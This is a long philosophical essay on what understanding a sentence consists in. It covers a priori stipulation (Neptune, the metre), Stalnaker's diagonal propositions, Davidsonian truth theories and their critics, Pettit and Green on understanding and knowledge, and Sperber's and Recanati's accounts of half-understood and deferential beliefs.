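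García-Carpintero takes a position between Donnellan's and Jeshion's. He concedes to Jeshion that Leverrier may well understand a thought about Neptune itself. But understanding a thought gives no reason to believe it, and knowing how one has decided to use a word gives reason to believe only something general. Leverrier had other reasons, because he knew a lot about Uranus, the Sun and the Earth and could reasonably infer that there was another body in the same system. He may therefore have known something about Neptune itself before anyone saw it, but from astronomy rather than from his choice of a name. The people who coined "Newman 1" had no comparable reasons.

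The same puzzle arises in pure mathematics, where the truths are necessary. García-Carpintero, following Jeshion, gives an example about sizes of infinite sets. There are more sets of whole numbers than there are whole numbers, although both collections are infinite. Suppose that somebody gives the name "Kappa" to the number of sizes of infinity between these two, whatever it is. She then knows that Kappa is the number of sizes in between. If in fact there are none, Kappa is zero, and the truth her sentence expresses is the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians have shown that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, and she has not settled it by introducing a name.

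If the puzzle were only about contingent truths, a philosopher could answer it by denying that "Neptune disturbs Uranus" is contingent, or that Leverrier knows it a priori. Neither answer helps with Kappa. The question is how somebody can so easily reach a truth that others can reach only with great effort, and Donnellan's distinction at least addresses it.

### Stalnaker's matrix

The truth of an utterance depends on facts in two ways, which Stalnaker illustrates in *Assertion Revisited* with an exchange between a policeman and a driver whose licence requires him to wear glasses. The driver says "I've got contacts", and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. Facts about language and the speaker determine whether the driver's words are about lenses or friends, and other facts determine whether what he said is true. A listener may be ignorant of either kind of fact,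 and in *Assertion* (1978) Stalnaker had proposed a way of representing both using possible worlds.

His method applies to the sentence in Jonny's quiz book. Call the sentence S, and suppose a hearer has narrowed the possibilities to three worlds. In world i, S means that Edinburgh is the capital, and Edinburgh is the capital. In world j, S means that Glasgow is the capital, but Edinburgh is the capital. In world k, S means that Glasgow is the capital, and Glasgow is the capital.

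Each row of the matrix shows whether S, with the meaning it has in one world, would be true in each of the three worlds.

| Meaning that S has in | World i (capital: Edinburgh) | World j (capital: Edinburgh) | World k (capital: Glasgow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World i: Edinburgh is the capital | **T** | T | F |
| World j: Glasgow is the capital | F | **F** | T |
| World k: Glasgow is the capital | F | F | **T** |

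Reading along a row keeps the meaning of S fixed and varies the facts about Scotland. Kripke does this when he asks whether the stick might have been longer than a metre, since he uses "one metre" with its actual meaning. He remarks that people might have used the words "two plus two equals four" to say that seven is even, and that this does not make it contingent that two plus two equals four. Reading down a column varies the meaning of S and keeps the facts about Scotland fixed.

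The hearer does not know which row gives the actual meaning of S, so no single row represents what he learns when someone tells him that S is true. To represent that, we evaluate S at each world using the meaning it has in that world. The results are the bold entries on the diagonal, T, F, T. The set of worlds with T on the diagonal, here i and k, is called the diagonal proposition.

So when the hearer learns that S is true, he can rule out only j, which leaves i and k. The capital is Edinburgh in i and Glasgow in k, so he still cannot say which city it is. To know that Edinburgh is the capital, he would have to rule out k, which would leave i and j. Neither set of worlds contains the other. S is true in k, but Edinburgh is not the capital there. Edinburgh is the capital in j, but S is false there, and any Scot who knows the capital but reads no Chinese cannot rule out j.

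World k also represents Jonny's mistake, since it is the world where his beliefs that S is true and that Glasgow is the capital are both correct.

Three worlds are too few to show what a translation adds. World i is the only one of the three in which S means that Edinburgh is the capital, so a hearer who learned the translation would be left with i and would know the capital without being told that S is true. The model therefore needs a fourth world, l, in which S means that Edinburgh is the capital but the capital is Glasgow. On the diagonal, S is false in l. Learning that S is true now leaves i and k, while learning the translation leaves i and l. In both cases the capital is Edinburgh in one remaining world and Glasgow in the other. If the hearer learns both things, only i remains.

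The larger model also explains why knowing that a sentence is true is so easy to confuse with knowing what it says. Suppose a hearer already has the translation, so that only i and l are live possibilities. S has the same meaning in both, so both rows are true in i and false in l, and so is the diagonal. For this hearer, learning that S is true rules out the same world, l, as learning that Edinburgh is the capital. Stalnaker treats this as the normal case in conversation. Speakers presume that their hearers understand them, which in his model means that the rows are the same across the worlds the hearers take seriously.

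Many hearers fall between Jonny and Chen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, O'Leary has just met a man called Lloyd. He also knows "I. L. Humberstone" as the name of whoever wrote the article "Direction of Fit". When Daniels tells him "Lloyd is I. L. Humberstone", O'Leary can work out that the sentence expresses a truth only if the man in front of him wrote that article. The diagonal proposition therefore gives him new information about the man.

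How much a person learns from knowing that a sentence is true thus depends on how many meanings he has already excluded. The matrix for S rests on the assumption that Jonny knows the sentence is about which of two cities is the capital, but he has no idea what it is about. A fuller model would need a row for every meaning the characters might have, and Chen's assurance would rule out only the worlds in which S means something false. Every candidate for the capital would still be possible for Jonny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that saying "It's cold today" to a Chinese speaker will not tell him anything about the weather if he has no idea what the English word "cold" means.

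### Neptune on the diagonal

To model the sentence "Neptune disturbs Uranus", suppose there are two candidate planets, A and B. Planet A disturbs Uranus in world u, and planet B does in world v. Leverrier makes the same stipulation in both worlds, so "Neptune" names A in u and B in v.

| Meaning that the sentence has in | World u (A disturbs Uranus) | World v (B disturbs Uranus) |
|---|---|---|
| World u: A disturbs Uranus | **T** | F |
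| World v: B disturbs Uranus | F | **T** |

Each row contains an F, so the sentence expresses a contingent truth whichever planet the name refers to. But the diagonal is true throughout, because the sentence is true in every world where Leverrier has made his stipulation and exactly one planet disturbs Uranus. The sentence can therefore be contingent and still easy to know, since Leverrier knows the diagonal a priori. Similarly, "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else.

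A proposition that is true in all the live worlds rules out none of them. Leverrier therefore learns less from his stipulation than Jonny learns from Chen, who enabled him to rule out j. To rule out v, Leverrier needs evidence about planets. On this model, Kripke seems right to suspect that the definer of the metre has learned no new fact. "One metre" would have named whatever length the stick had, so the definer cannot use his definition to tell a world where the stick is longer from one where it is shorter.

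Rufino thinks the metre differs from Neptune here because a person with the right authority can create a standard of measurement by declaring it, much as an employer can fire someone by saying so, but nobody can make an astronomical fact true by declaring it. Rufino is right about the standard. But the declaration did not change the stick, whose length was already a contingent fact. It settled which length people would call a metre.

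Stalnaker denies that the diagonal is part of what a sentence means. He says that words have their ordinary meanings, and that hearers fall back on the diagonal only when the ordinary meaning could not be what the speaker wanted to convey. He also explains the matrix in terms of what the words mean in each world, so the matrix cannot be what gives them their meaning. García-Carpintero wants to include the diagonal in a sentence's full meaning alongside the ordinary content, and admits that Stalnaker would probably object. He argues that this gives Leverrier something to know by understanding his own sentence, which answers Jeshion better than knowledge about a string of words. The matrix gives the same result on either view, and Leverrier still does not know which planet he has named.

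The method works less well for Kappa, because mathematical truths do not vary from one possible world to another. If there are no sizes of infinity in between, then "Kappa" names zero in every world where someone makes the stipulation, and every entry in the matrix is T. The model therefore assigns the same knowledge to the person who coined the name and to a mathematician who somehow established that the number is zero, since neither would rule out any worlds.

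The model does the same with Γ, the name for whichever of Goldbach's conjecture and its denial is true. Γ picks out the same proposition in every possible world, so the diagonal and the rows never differ, and on this model anyone who has heard of the conjecture knows the answer. One could add worlds in which people use "prime" to mean something else, but that would represent a reader who does not know what a prime number is, and the schoolchild who wonders about Goldbach's conjecture does know.

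## What understanding a sentence consists in

Stalnaker's matrices show which possibilities Jonny can rule out, given what the sentence means in each world, but they do not explain what it is to understand the sentence. One way to approach that question is to ask what Chen has that Jonny lacks.

A natural answer is that understanding a sentence is knowing its truth-conditions, that is, how things would have to be for it to be true. If Jonny learned every fact except those about language, he would know everything about Edinburgh but still could not say whether the Chinese sentence was true, whereas Chen could tell at once. Dorit Bar-On, Claire Horisk and William Lycan argue in this way that knowing what a sentence means is at least knowing a truth-condition.

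*Linguistic Understanding and Knowledge of Truth-conditions* objects that the argument doesn't make clear what counts as one fact. Suppose that Hesperus being a planet and Phosphorus being a planet are the same fact. Then a Babylonian could know that fact, understand "Phosphorus is a planet", and still not know that the sentence is true. If they are two facts, the paper holds, being able to assign truth values no longer amounts to knowing truth-conditions. Even so, it is hard to see how Chen could understand the sentence with no idea of what would make it true.

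### Truth theories

In 1967 the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that a theory of truth for a language could do the work of a theory of meaning. Such a theory has axioms for single words and for the ways of combining them. A tiny one for German might have three:

1. "Schnee" refers to snow.
2. "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is white.
3. A sentence made of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

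It follows that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call a statement of this form a T-sentence. A few more axioms, for "Gras", "ist grün" and words such as "and", would yield T-sentences for many German sentences that nobody has yet said. This is much of the appeal, because people understand sentences they have never met. Gross (2010) notes in *Knowledge of Meaning, Conscious and Unconscious* that someone who understands "The shoe is behind the book" also understands "The book is behind the shoe".

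Davidson thought that anyone who knew what a good theory of this kind states would know enough to understand the language. The problem is that "if and only if" requires only that the two sides be both true or both false. Chen could say that the Chinese sentence and "Paris is the capital of France" meet this requirement. By the same standard, it is correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

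Davidson replied that no theory that derives the truth conditions of sentences from their parts would imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. To imply this, its axioms would have to make "Schnee" refer to grass and "ist weiss" apply to green things. The theory would then count "Gras ist weiss" as true, since grass is green, and any German speaker could see that this is wrong.

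In 1976 the philosopher John Foster showed that a theory with a smaller change still passes this test. Suppose the second axiom is that "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is white *and grass is green*. Grass is green, so the addition doesn't change which things the predicate is true of, and every T-sentence that follows is still correct. But someone who learned German from this theory would think that people who called snow white were also talking about grass.

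Requiring T-sentences to hold in every possible world would exclude Foster's addition, since grass might have been purple. Soames therefore replaced it with "and arithmetic is incomplete", meaning that no single system of axioms suffices to prove every truth of arithmetic, as Kurt Gödel proved. This is true in every possible world, so the requirement does not exclude it.

Soames (1992) argues in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding* that knowing the right T-sentences for a language is not enough to understand it. He imagines a learner of Italian who knows that "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. Because she also knows that arithmetic is incomplete, she cannot work out whether the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city or that Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete. If she is equally unsure about every other Italian sentence,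 she does not understand the language, although she believes nothing false about it. Anyone who knows what a sentence means can work out its truth-condition, but knowing the truth-condition is not enough to work out the meaning.

Jonny could be in her position. If Chen had told him that the Chinese sentence was true, and that it was true if and only if Edinburgh was the capital of Scotland, he would have got the question about Glasgow right and still not known what the sentence said.

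### Repairs to the theory

Every truth theory also yields unwanted T-sentences. If it follows from the three axioms that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, it also follows that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white and snow is snow. The usual remedy is to count only the T-sentence with a canonical proof, which takes the sentence apart, applies the axioms for its words, and combines the results.

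Soames complains that the restriction to canonical proofs does nothing to make the theory true and serves only to pick out translations. If translations are what matter, he argues, a set of translation rules would do as well. Heck replies in *Meaning and Truth-Conditions* that a sentence's meaning depends entirely on its words and their arrangement, so a proof that draws on anything else uses something that is not part of the meaning. Richard Larson and Gabriel Segal build the restriction into the theory by allowing only the inferences that a canonical proof needs. Heck's answer seems right, but it does not solve Foster's problem, because Foster's altered axiom for "ist weiss" yields the altered T-sentence by a canonical proof.

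Davidson answered Foster by asking how someone might have arrived at the theory. He imagined a radical interpreter, who knows nothing of a language and must construct a truth theory for it by observing which sentences its speakers accept and in which circumstances. He thought any theory that best fitted this evidence would give acceptable interpretations. Heck finds no real argument for this in Davidson's writings. Arithmetic is incomplete in all circumstances, so the interpreter cannot tell from the circumstances alone whether people who accept "Schnee ist weiss" are also committing themselves to a claim about arithmetic.

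She could easily tell if she could consult their beliefs, because many people who think that snow is white know no logic. But Davidson held that she had to work out people's beliefs and the meanings of their words together, from the same evidence. Heck concludes that the solution works only if the facts about which sentences people accept, and when, determine everything about their minds. That is close to behaviourism, which reduces the mind to dispositions to behave, and few philosophers would accept it just to save a theory of meaning.

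Heck's own defence starts from conversation. Fred tells Barney "Bedrock is cold", and Bedrock is the town where they live. Barney trusts Fred about the weather but not about the town's finances. Suppose Barney knows only that the sentence is true if and only if Bedrock is cold. If the town is both cold and broke, this T-sentence would be correct even if Fred's words meant that Bedrock is broke. So Barney cannot tell which of Fred's beliefs he is hearing, or whether he should rely on it.

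Fred and Barney both know many correct T-sentences for these words, including one that ends "and water is wet". But when Fred speaks, he counts on Barney to use the plain one, and Barney knows this. For Heck, a T-sentence gives the meaning of a sentence when speakers and listeners use it in this way. Heck admits to not yet being able to say what this use consists in. A critic could suspect that it consists in treating the T-sentence as a statement of what the words mean, which would bring meaning back into the account.

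### The gap one level up

Even if somebody solved all these problems, a reader could still know that a T-sentence is true without understanding it, as Jonny does with the line of Chinese. One example is "'Some pelagic fish are ovoviviparous' is true if and only if some pelagic fish are ovoviviparous." Any reader of English can see from its form that it is correct. But a reader who does not know that pelagic fish live in the open sea, or that the eggs of ovoviviparous animals hatch inside the mother, does not know what it states.

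The English philosopher Michael Dummett objected to Davidson that someone can know an axiom is true without knowing what it states. *Should We Be Modest?* (Özaltun 2022) illustrates the objection with the axiom "'Moses' denotes Moses". Someone who has never heard of Moses can tell that the axiom is true, but learns from it only that the name belongs to Moses, whoever or whatever that may be. To master the name, she has to know what the axiom states. Davidson's theory therefore presupposes a grasp of the basic concepts that its axioms involve.

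Dummett called a theory of meaning modest if it only matches words with concepts that its audience already has. He called it full-blooded if it also explains what having those concepts consists in, and he thought that a satisfactory theory had to be full-blooded. He argued that a modest theory makes language a code for thoughts that people could have without it. For example, a small child who can already sort square things from other things might learn the word "square". Even if she already had the concept, her skill at sorting does not explain what attaching a word to it is. She shows that she has attached the word by calling square things "square".

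John McDowell, who defended modest theories against Dummett, denied that they turn language into a code. He argued that they would do so only if hearers received bare noises and had to guess at the thoughts behind them. In his view, people who know a language hear what the speaker is saying in the words. McDowell also doubted that a full-blooded theory was possible. Dummett wanted to describe speech without mentioning what anyone was saying, yet still show that people speak for reasons. McDowell thought that leaving out the content would also hide the reasons.

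Özaltun thinks that McDowell succeeds in shifting the burden of proof, but that Dummett could still ask why words have the contents they have. People hear the meaning in the words at once, which shows how closely the two are connected but does not explain the connection. A modest theory of Chinese would still be what Jonny needs, since he already has the concepts of Scotland and of a capital, but it would not help the reader puzzled by the fish.

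### Use, inference and acquaintance

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett took from Wittgenstein the idea that knowing what a word means is being able to use it correctly. He thought that understanding a sentence is being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. By that standard the schoolchild understands Goldbach's conjecture, though she might not be able to follow a proof of it.

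On this view, nothing guarantees that the conjecture is either true or false, because there may be no proof or counterexample to find. Γ names whichever of the conjecture and its denial is true, so it might then name nothing. Few mathematicians would give up that much ordinary logic for a theory of understanding.

Other use theories require less. On these theories, a person understands "Cats purr" if she has mastered its place in the practice of making, challenging and justifying assertions. She knows roughly when to assert it, what would make her take it back, and what follows from it. Soames, who is not a use theorist, describes young children similarly. A child manages well enough if he knows that people should say "Momma is working" only if Momma is working, and he doesn't need a concept of truth to know that.

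Jonny's failure to understand the line of Chinese is better described as not knowing how to use it than as not knowing a T-sentence for it. Someone who understands "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" can infer that Scotland has a capital and that Glasgow is not the capital. Jonny can draw neither conclusion from the line of Chinese, and he would not know how to reply if a Chinese reader challenged it.

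It is hard to say which inferences a person has to accept to understand a sentence. Timothy Williamson describes a man, Peter, who denies that all vixens are vixens because he thinks the sentence implies that there are some vixens, and he believes that reports of vixens are the work of a conspiracy. Peter is wrong about foxes, and most logicians would say he is wrong about "all" as well, but Williamson thinks he understands the sentence as well as anyone. A use theorist can reply that the community's practice, not Peter's, settles what the words mean, but then Peter's understanding of them does not consist in his own habits of inference.

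*Linguistic Understanding and Knowledge of Truth-conditions* raises two more problems for use theories. First, an assertion can be reasonable without being true, so a person who knew only when it was reasonable to say something would still be missing part of its meaning. Second, some people can make the right remarks at the right moments about things they do not understand. A use theorist may answer that enough questions would expose them. But then they would differ from people who do understand only in how long they could keep going, and many people feel that there is more to the difference.

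The view that understanding a sentence is knowing its truth-conditions has awkward cases too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell a beech from an elm. He surely understood "That tree is a beech", although he had no clear idea of how things would differ if the tree were an elm. The usual explanation is that he deferred to people who can tell the trees apart.

Acquaintance, in the everyday sense, with the things a sentence is about is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Nobody alive has met Moses, yet plenty of people understand sentences about him. They need to know more than that somebody bore the name, but they can learn it from books and other speakers. Jonny could be standing outside Edinburgh Castle with the quiz book in his hand, and he would understand the characters no better. Bertrand Russell held that nobody can understand a proposition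 without being acquainted with everything that makes it up, but he used "acquainted" in a stricter sense. He did not think that people were acquainted in this sense with cities or historical figures, and he treated most ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

All these proposals suggest that understanding a sentence is knowing what it means. Pettit (2003), in *Understanding language*, argues that this is a mistake. His best-known counterexample, which Green (2009) discusses at length in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, concerns a traveller in Germany who comes across the word "Krankenschwester" and asks a kindly old man on a bench what it means. The man correctly answers that it means "nurse", but he is senile, knows no English, and says the same thing to every tourist.

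The traveller's belief is true and he has some reason for it, but he is right only by luck, and most epistemologists deny that such a belief is knowledge. Pettit holds that the traveller still understands the word. If a German tells him "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", he will correctly take her to be saying that the nurse is nice. He has the right meaning without knowing that it is right, whereas Jonny knows that his sentence is true but attaches no meaning to it.

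Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett reply that the traveller does know what the word means. They think that if he were in a ballroom with six Germans and six English people who speak no German, and someone asked how many of the thirteen know what "Krankenschwester" means, the natural answer would be seven. Green does not share the intuition, since the traveller is still worse placed than the Germans, and the reply does seem to rely on how much better placed he is than the English.

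Green agrees with Pettit that the traveller lacks knowledge, but denies that he understands the word. Green compares him to a person who correctly guesses the number of jelly beans in a jar. That person may be ready to answer any question about the number correctly, but that doesn't mean they understand how many beans there are. This comparison is weak, because nobody talks of understanding how many beans there are, even when the number isn't a guess. Green's other example is closer. A man wins a gadget in a raffle, has no idea what it is for, and guesses correctly that it attaches to his bicycle's power meter. Once he has attached it, but before he sees it work, he is ready to use it correctly, but it would be odd to say that he understands it.

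After a few conversations in which "nurse" makes sense every time, the traveller has good evidence about the word, and everyone can agree that he both understands it and knows what it means. Green makes the same point about another of Pettit's cases, in which lightning strikes a tourist in Munich and leaves him able to follow German. The tourist finds that the people around him are saying sensible things about a man whom lightning has just hit, which is already some reason to think that he is hearing them correctly. A case of understanding without knowledge therefore has to be set before any such evidence comes in. It is not obvious how to describe the person at that moment, which helps to explain why opinions differ.

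Heck's view of communication suggests a test of whether the traveller understands. If understanding an utterance is what puts a person in a position to learn from it, then the traveller should come to know that the nurse is nice when he is told so. He probably does not, because his belief rests on the old man's lucky answer. This counts against Pettit, but only for those who already think of understanding as a route to knowledge.

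Knowing what a sentence means is not enough for understanding it, even if understanding always brings that knowledge. Green imagines that a reliable source tells him that a sentence of Hopi, a language he does not speak, means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. He would then know what the sentence means, but he doubts that he would understand it. An English example is "No brain trauma is too minor to ignore". Most readers take it as advice to attend to every brain trauma, however small. Strictly, it means that one should ignore them all, and someone could know this on good authority and still be unable to read the sentence that way.

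Jonny knows from Chen's translation what the line of Chinese says, but he cannot tell which characters stand for Edinburgh, and he would not understand the next line if it used the same characters to say something else. He understands the sentence in roughly the way a tourist understands a phrase from a phrasebook.

The strongest evidence that speakers have and use knowledge of meaning comes from how they explain themselves. In Gross's example, a woman says in German that there are apples in the fridge, "Es sind Äpfel im Kühlschrank". A learner overhears her and asks why she mentioned apes. She tells him that "Äpfel" means apples. Her knowledge of what the words mean was part of her reason for choosing them, and would have been even if nobody had asked. Heck, in *Reason and Language*, argues similarly from a letter of reference in which a professor writes only that a student is punctual and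 has excellent penmanship. Readers work out what he thinks of the student by asking why he said that and nothing else, and they could not ask this without knowing what he had said. Heck notes that Dummett came to doubt his earlier view that understanding a language is a purely practical ability.

Many philosophers and linguists also credit speakers with unconscious knowledge of the axioms of a theory like Davidson's. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1986) stresses that they mean "knowledge" literally. But it is unlike the knowledge about apples, because nobody can report it just by reflecting and, as Gross observes, a student who changes her mind in a linguistics class about which theory is right goes on talking exactly as before.

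Soames doubts that knowledge of either kind explains understanding. An English speaker knows that "snow is white" means that snow is white, but he argues that in many such cases she knows this because she understands the sentence. If so, her understanding cannot consist in that knowledge.

Pettit's own proposal is that native speakers typically understand speech by hearing it as already having content, much as people with normal sight see a face without inferring it from patches of colour. This fits the experience of listening to one's own language, and it explains why Green's Hopi sentence still seems opaque after someone has translated it. It fits less well with reading in a foreign language, where a student may work out a sentence word by word and still understand it perfectly.

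### Explaining one sentence by another

Chen's translation helps Jonny only because Jonny understands English. If Chen had translated the line into Finnish, Jonny would have had two sentences he could not read. He could even memorize a manual that paired every Chinese sentence with a Finnish one of the same meaning. Ludwig (2018) points out in *Truth theoretic Semantics and Its Limits* that a person can know what such a manual states without understanding either language.

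Soames observes that people can end the series of translations by converting what they hear into a private language of thought only if they already understand that inner language. If they do, any mechanical way of pairing outer sentences with inner ones will serve, and they need no inner truth theory. If they do not, the inner sentences are in the same position as the Finnish ones. Dummett made the same objection to the idea that a concept has a representation in the mind apart from the word for it, since we would have to ask what made it a representation of that concept. A version of this worry about computers, whose symbols seem to lead only to further symbols, is called the symbol grounding problem.

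So understanding cannot always consist in having a translation. Dummett thought that it ultimately consists in what speakers can do, while McDowell and Pettit thought that it consists in what they can hear. Soames thinks that a theory of meaning need not settle this, since its job is to pair sentences with the propositions they express, and it can do this in terms that would teach nobody the language. Whatever understanding ultimately consists in, Jonny already has it for English. He can correct his answer about Glasgow without first translating "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" into anything else.

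## Believing what one only half understands

Most people fall somewhere between Jonny and Chen in how well they understand much of what they read. Suppose that Ruth, who last studied mathematics at school, reads the news report *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 5 December 2026). She learns that OpenAI has posted six papers disproving something called the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and that a computer has checked the proof of the central theorem. She trusts the report, and at lunch she tells a colleague that the conjecture is false. When he asks what it was about, she can tell him only that it was about spheres.

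The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Roughly, a continuous match involves no tearing, and a smooth match involves no creasing either. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) explains the result to children by describing a "wrinkled" sphere that nobody could iron smooth without cutting it. Ruth could repeat this, but she has no idea what a wrinkle would be in four dimensions. She remembers that Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, and concludes that he must have made a mistake. But his proof is about three-dimensional spaces, and it still stands.

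Ruth can know that the conjecture is false without knowing what it says, much as Jonny knows that a line of Chinese is true. Her knowledge is about a claim she can name. The report also tells her, in English, that some space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. It is harder to say whether she believes or knows this.

### Understanding the sentence and grasping the proposition

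Carter and colleagues would say that Ruth has linguistic understanding of the report but very little understanding of the proposition. Their example is the sentence "Grigory Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture". The mathematician Terence Tao has a rich understanding of what it says but, assuming he doesn't speak Polish, would not recognise the same claim in that language. Emily, an English fourteen-year-old with no interest in mathematics, understands the sentence as English. She learns from it only that somebody called Perelman did whatever it takes to prove something called the Poincaré conjecture, and she may not even realise that Poincaré was a person.

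A first-year maths student who has read a magazine article comes between the two. He knows that people illustrate the conjecture by wrapping a string around an object, and that the proof used a method called Ricci flow. Tao knows more and can do more with what he knows, such as working out what else Perelman must have proved along the way. Carter and colleagues think that understanding a proposition, like understanding geometry, means grasping how the parts fit together.

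Some of Tao's advantage seems to have little to do with this proposition, though. A student who hears about Ricci flow learns something about Perelman's proof but not necessarily more about what the sentence means, since the sentence doesn't describe the proof. If every relevant fact counted toward understanding a sentence, people would understand "Snow is white" better each time they learned something about snow. The important part of Tao's knowledge is his ability to explain what the conjecture means and what would count as proving it, which Ruth could not do for the result she read about.

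Like Ruth, experts may rely on colleagues or computers to be sure that a theorem is true, but they don't need help with what its words mean. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted by the news because one of OpenAI's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison helped to invent. Nobody had to explain to Morrison what the theorem says. But a computer had checked only the other proof, so Morrison invited people to help write a computer-checkable version of the one that uses the modules.

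### Sperber on half-understood beliefs

In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997) gives an account of beliefs like Ruth's. He calls a belief intuitive if you reason from it without thinking about why you hold it, as when you see leaves under a bare tree and believe that the tree has lost them. A reflective belief is held inside another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "My teacher, whom I trust on such matters, said that..." or "There is a proof that...". A student may accept a theorem because her teacher says it is true, and later accept the same theorem because she has followed the proof.

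One of Sperber's examples is a girl called Lisa, who hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then she thought "the Sun" was the name of a single object. She trusts the teacher and will repeat the sentence, but she can only guess that suns are things like the Sun. Another is Bob, who learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He believes this and will say so, but although he knows all the words, he has only the vaguest idea of what it would mean for the three to be one.

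Sperber accepts that people can simply add what they are told to their other beliefs. If a railway employee says that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, you will soon just believe that it does, and a few months later you may have forgotten who told you. But people can also quote and discuss ideas that they cannot yet think with. Sperber argues that Lisa is in this position because she does not yet have the concept that the teacher expressed. She can add to her beliefs only that there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by that.

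Sperber had argued earlier that reasoning freely from half-understood ideas would be risky because contradictions could go unnoticed. He later found this argument reasonable but not compelling, since human minds might be badly designed and reason that way anyway. Ruth's conclusion about Perelman is the kind of mistake he had in mind. She treated "the Poincaré conjecture is false" as if she knew which conjecture it was about.

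Sperber calls the content of a half-understood belief semi-propositional. His examples in the blog post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (2010) include a man's belief that he has a guardian angel, and the same man's belief that a budget deficit is bad, which he only half understands because he knows little economics. A content is propositional if the believer understands it well enough for ordinary purposes, meaning that she knows what would make it true or false as far as this matters to her.

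A half-understood belief can become a well-understood one. A child at first finds negative numbers odd because they don't fit her idea of a number, and she accepts them on her teacher's authority. After enough exercises, she uses them without thinking about the teacher. But when a child learns that God is everywhere, no exercise will settle what this means. Sperber saw a poster urging readers not to turn their backs on God, which would be impossible if God were literally everywhere, though the people who made it presumably believed that he is.

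Sperber claims that people always hold semi-propositional beliefs reflectively, usually because they trust the source. His fellow anthropologist Maurice Bloch disagrees. Bloch thinks witches are as obvious a part of the world to the Zande people of Africa as cows are. He also thinks most beliefs turn out to be half-understood if you press people about them. For example, he puts compost on his cabbages but can't fully explain how it helps, and he gets lost when a biochemist friend tries to tell him.

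The compost example is weak because Bloch understands his belief that compost makes cabbages grow better and lacks only an explanation of why it does. Sperber similarly replies that it takes a lot of questioning to show people that they don't understand something they thought they did. Most people cannot define knowledge, but they use the word "know" sensibly when they decide whom to trust.

Gergely, in *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, asks what it is like to hold a reflective belief in something one does not fully understand. On Sperber's account, a person who holds a reflective belief remains aware of her reasons for it. A child who believes that God is everywhere but has forgotten who told her does not seem to meet this condition. She could still have a general sense that grown-ups say so, but that is much less than remembering a particular teacher whom she trusts.

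### Borrowing a meaning from other people

The philosopher François Recanati holds that a half-understood belief is an ordinary belief with determinate content. Suppose a teacher tells her pupil that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A synecdoche is a figure of speech such as "all hands on deck", in which "hands" stands for sailors, but the pupil doesn't know that. Recanati argues in *Deferential Concepts* (2000) that the pupil can still believe what the teacher said. The word means the same when he uses it as when she does, so his belief is true if Cicero used many synecdoches and false if he did not.

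Using a word with the meaning that other people give it is called deference. In the standard example, Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If he pointed at a beech and said "That's an elm", he would be wrong, even though nothing in his head distinguished the two trees. His word "elm" applies to elms because other speakers can recognise them. Putnam relied on experts much less for "water", which he could easily tell from gin or olive oil. He would have needed a chemist only where some other liquid looked and tasted exactly like water.

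Tyler Burge extended the point from words to beliefs in 1979. He imagines a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years and now thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. There, his belief about his thigh may be true, and it is not a belief about arthritis. So what a person believes depends partly on how the people around him use words.

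If Burge is right, a person can believe a proposition that he misunderstands. The man in the original case believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, although nobody who understood "arthritis" properly would think so.

Recanati considers a woman who has no idea what arthritis is. Her doctor tells her that she has it, and she tells her husband. Keith Donnellan thought she believes only that she has an ailment *called* "arthritis". Moya and Grimaltos (2013) similarly argue in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs* that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it, and that the sentence she uses may mean something different from what she believes.

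Recanati replies that the woman and the doctor believe the same thing but think of it in different ways. When the doctor says "You have arthritis" and she says "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" both refer to her, but in different ways. Similarly, he thinks of the disease as a specialist does, and she thinks of it as what the doctor calls arthritis. She uses the word to think of the disease, but her thought is about the disease itself.

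Burge's patient supports this reading better than Recanati's does. When the doctor corrects him, he admits he was wrong about his thigh and does not claim he meant something else by "arthritis". The woman has no opinion that anyone could correct in this way. Donnellan's description of her seems at least as natural as Recanati's, especially on the day she first hears the word.

Philosophers also disagree about how other people's usage determines what someone means. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, think it can do so even if the speaker doesn't intend her words to mean whatever the experts mean. They think two people share a concept partly because of the historical connections between their thoughts. Ruth's thoughts about the four-dimensional sphere would then be about the same thing as Morrison's partly because they go back, through the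 news report, to the work of mathematicians.

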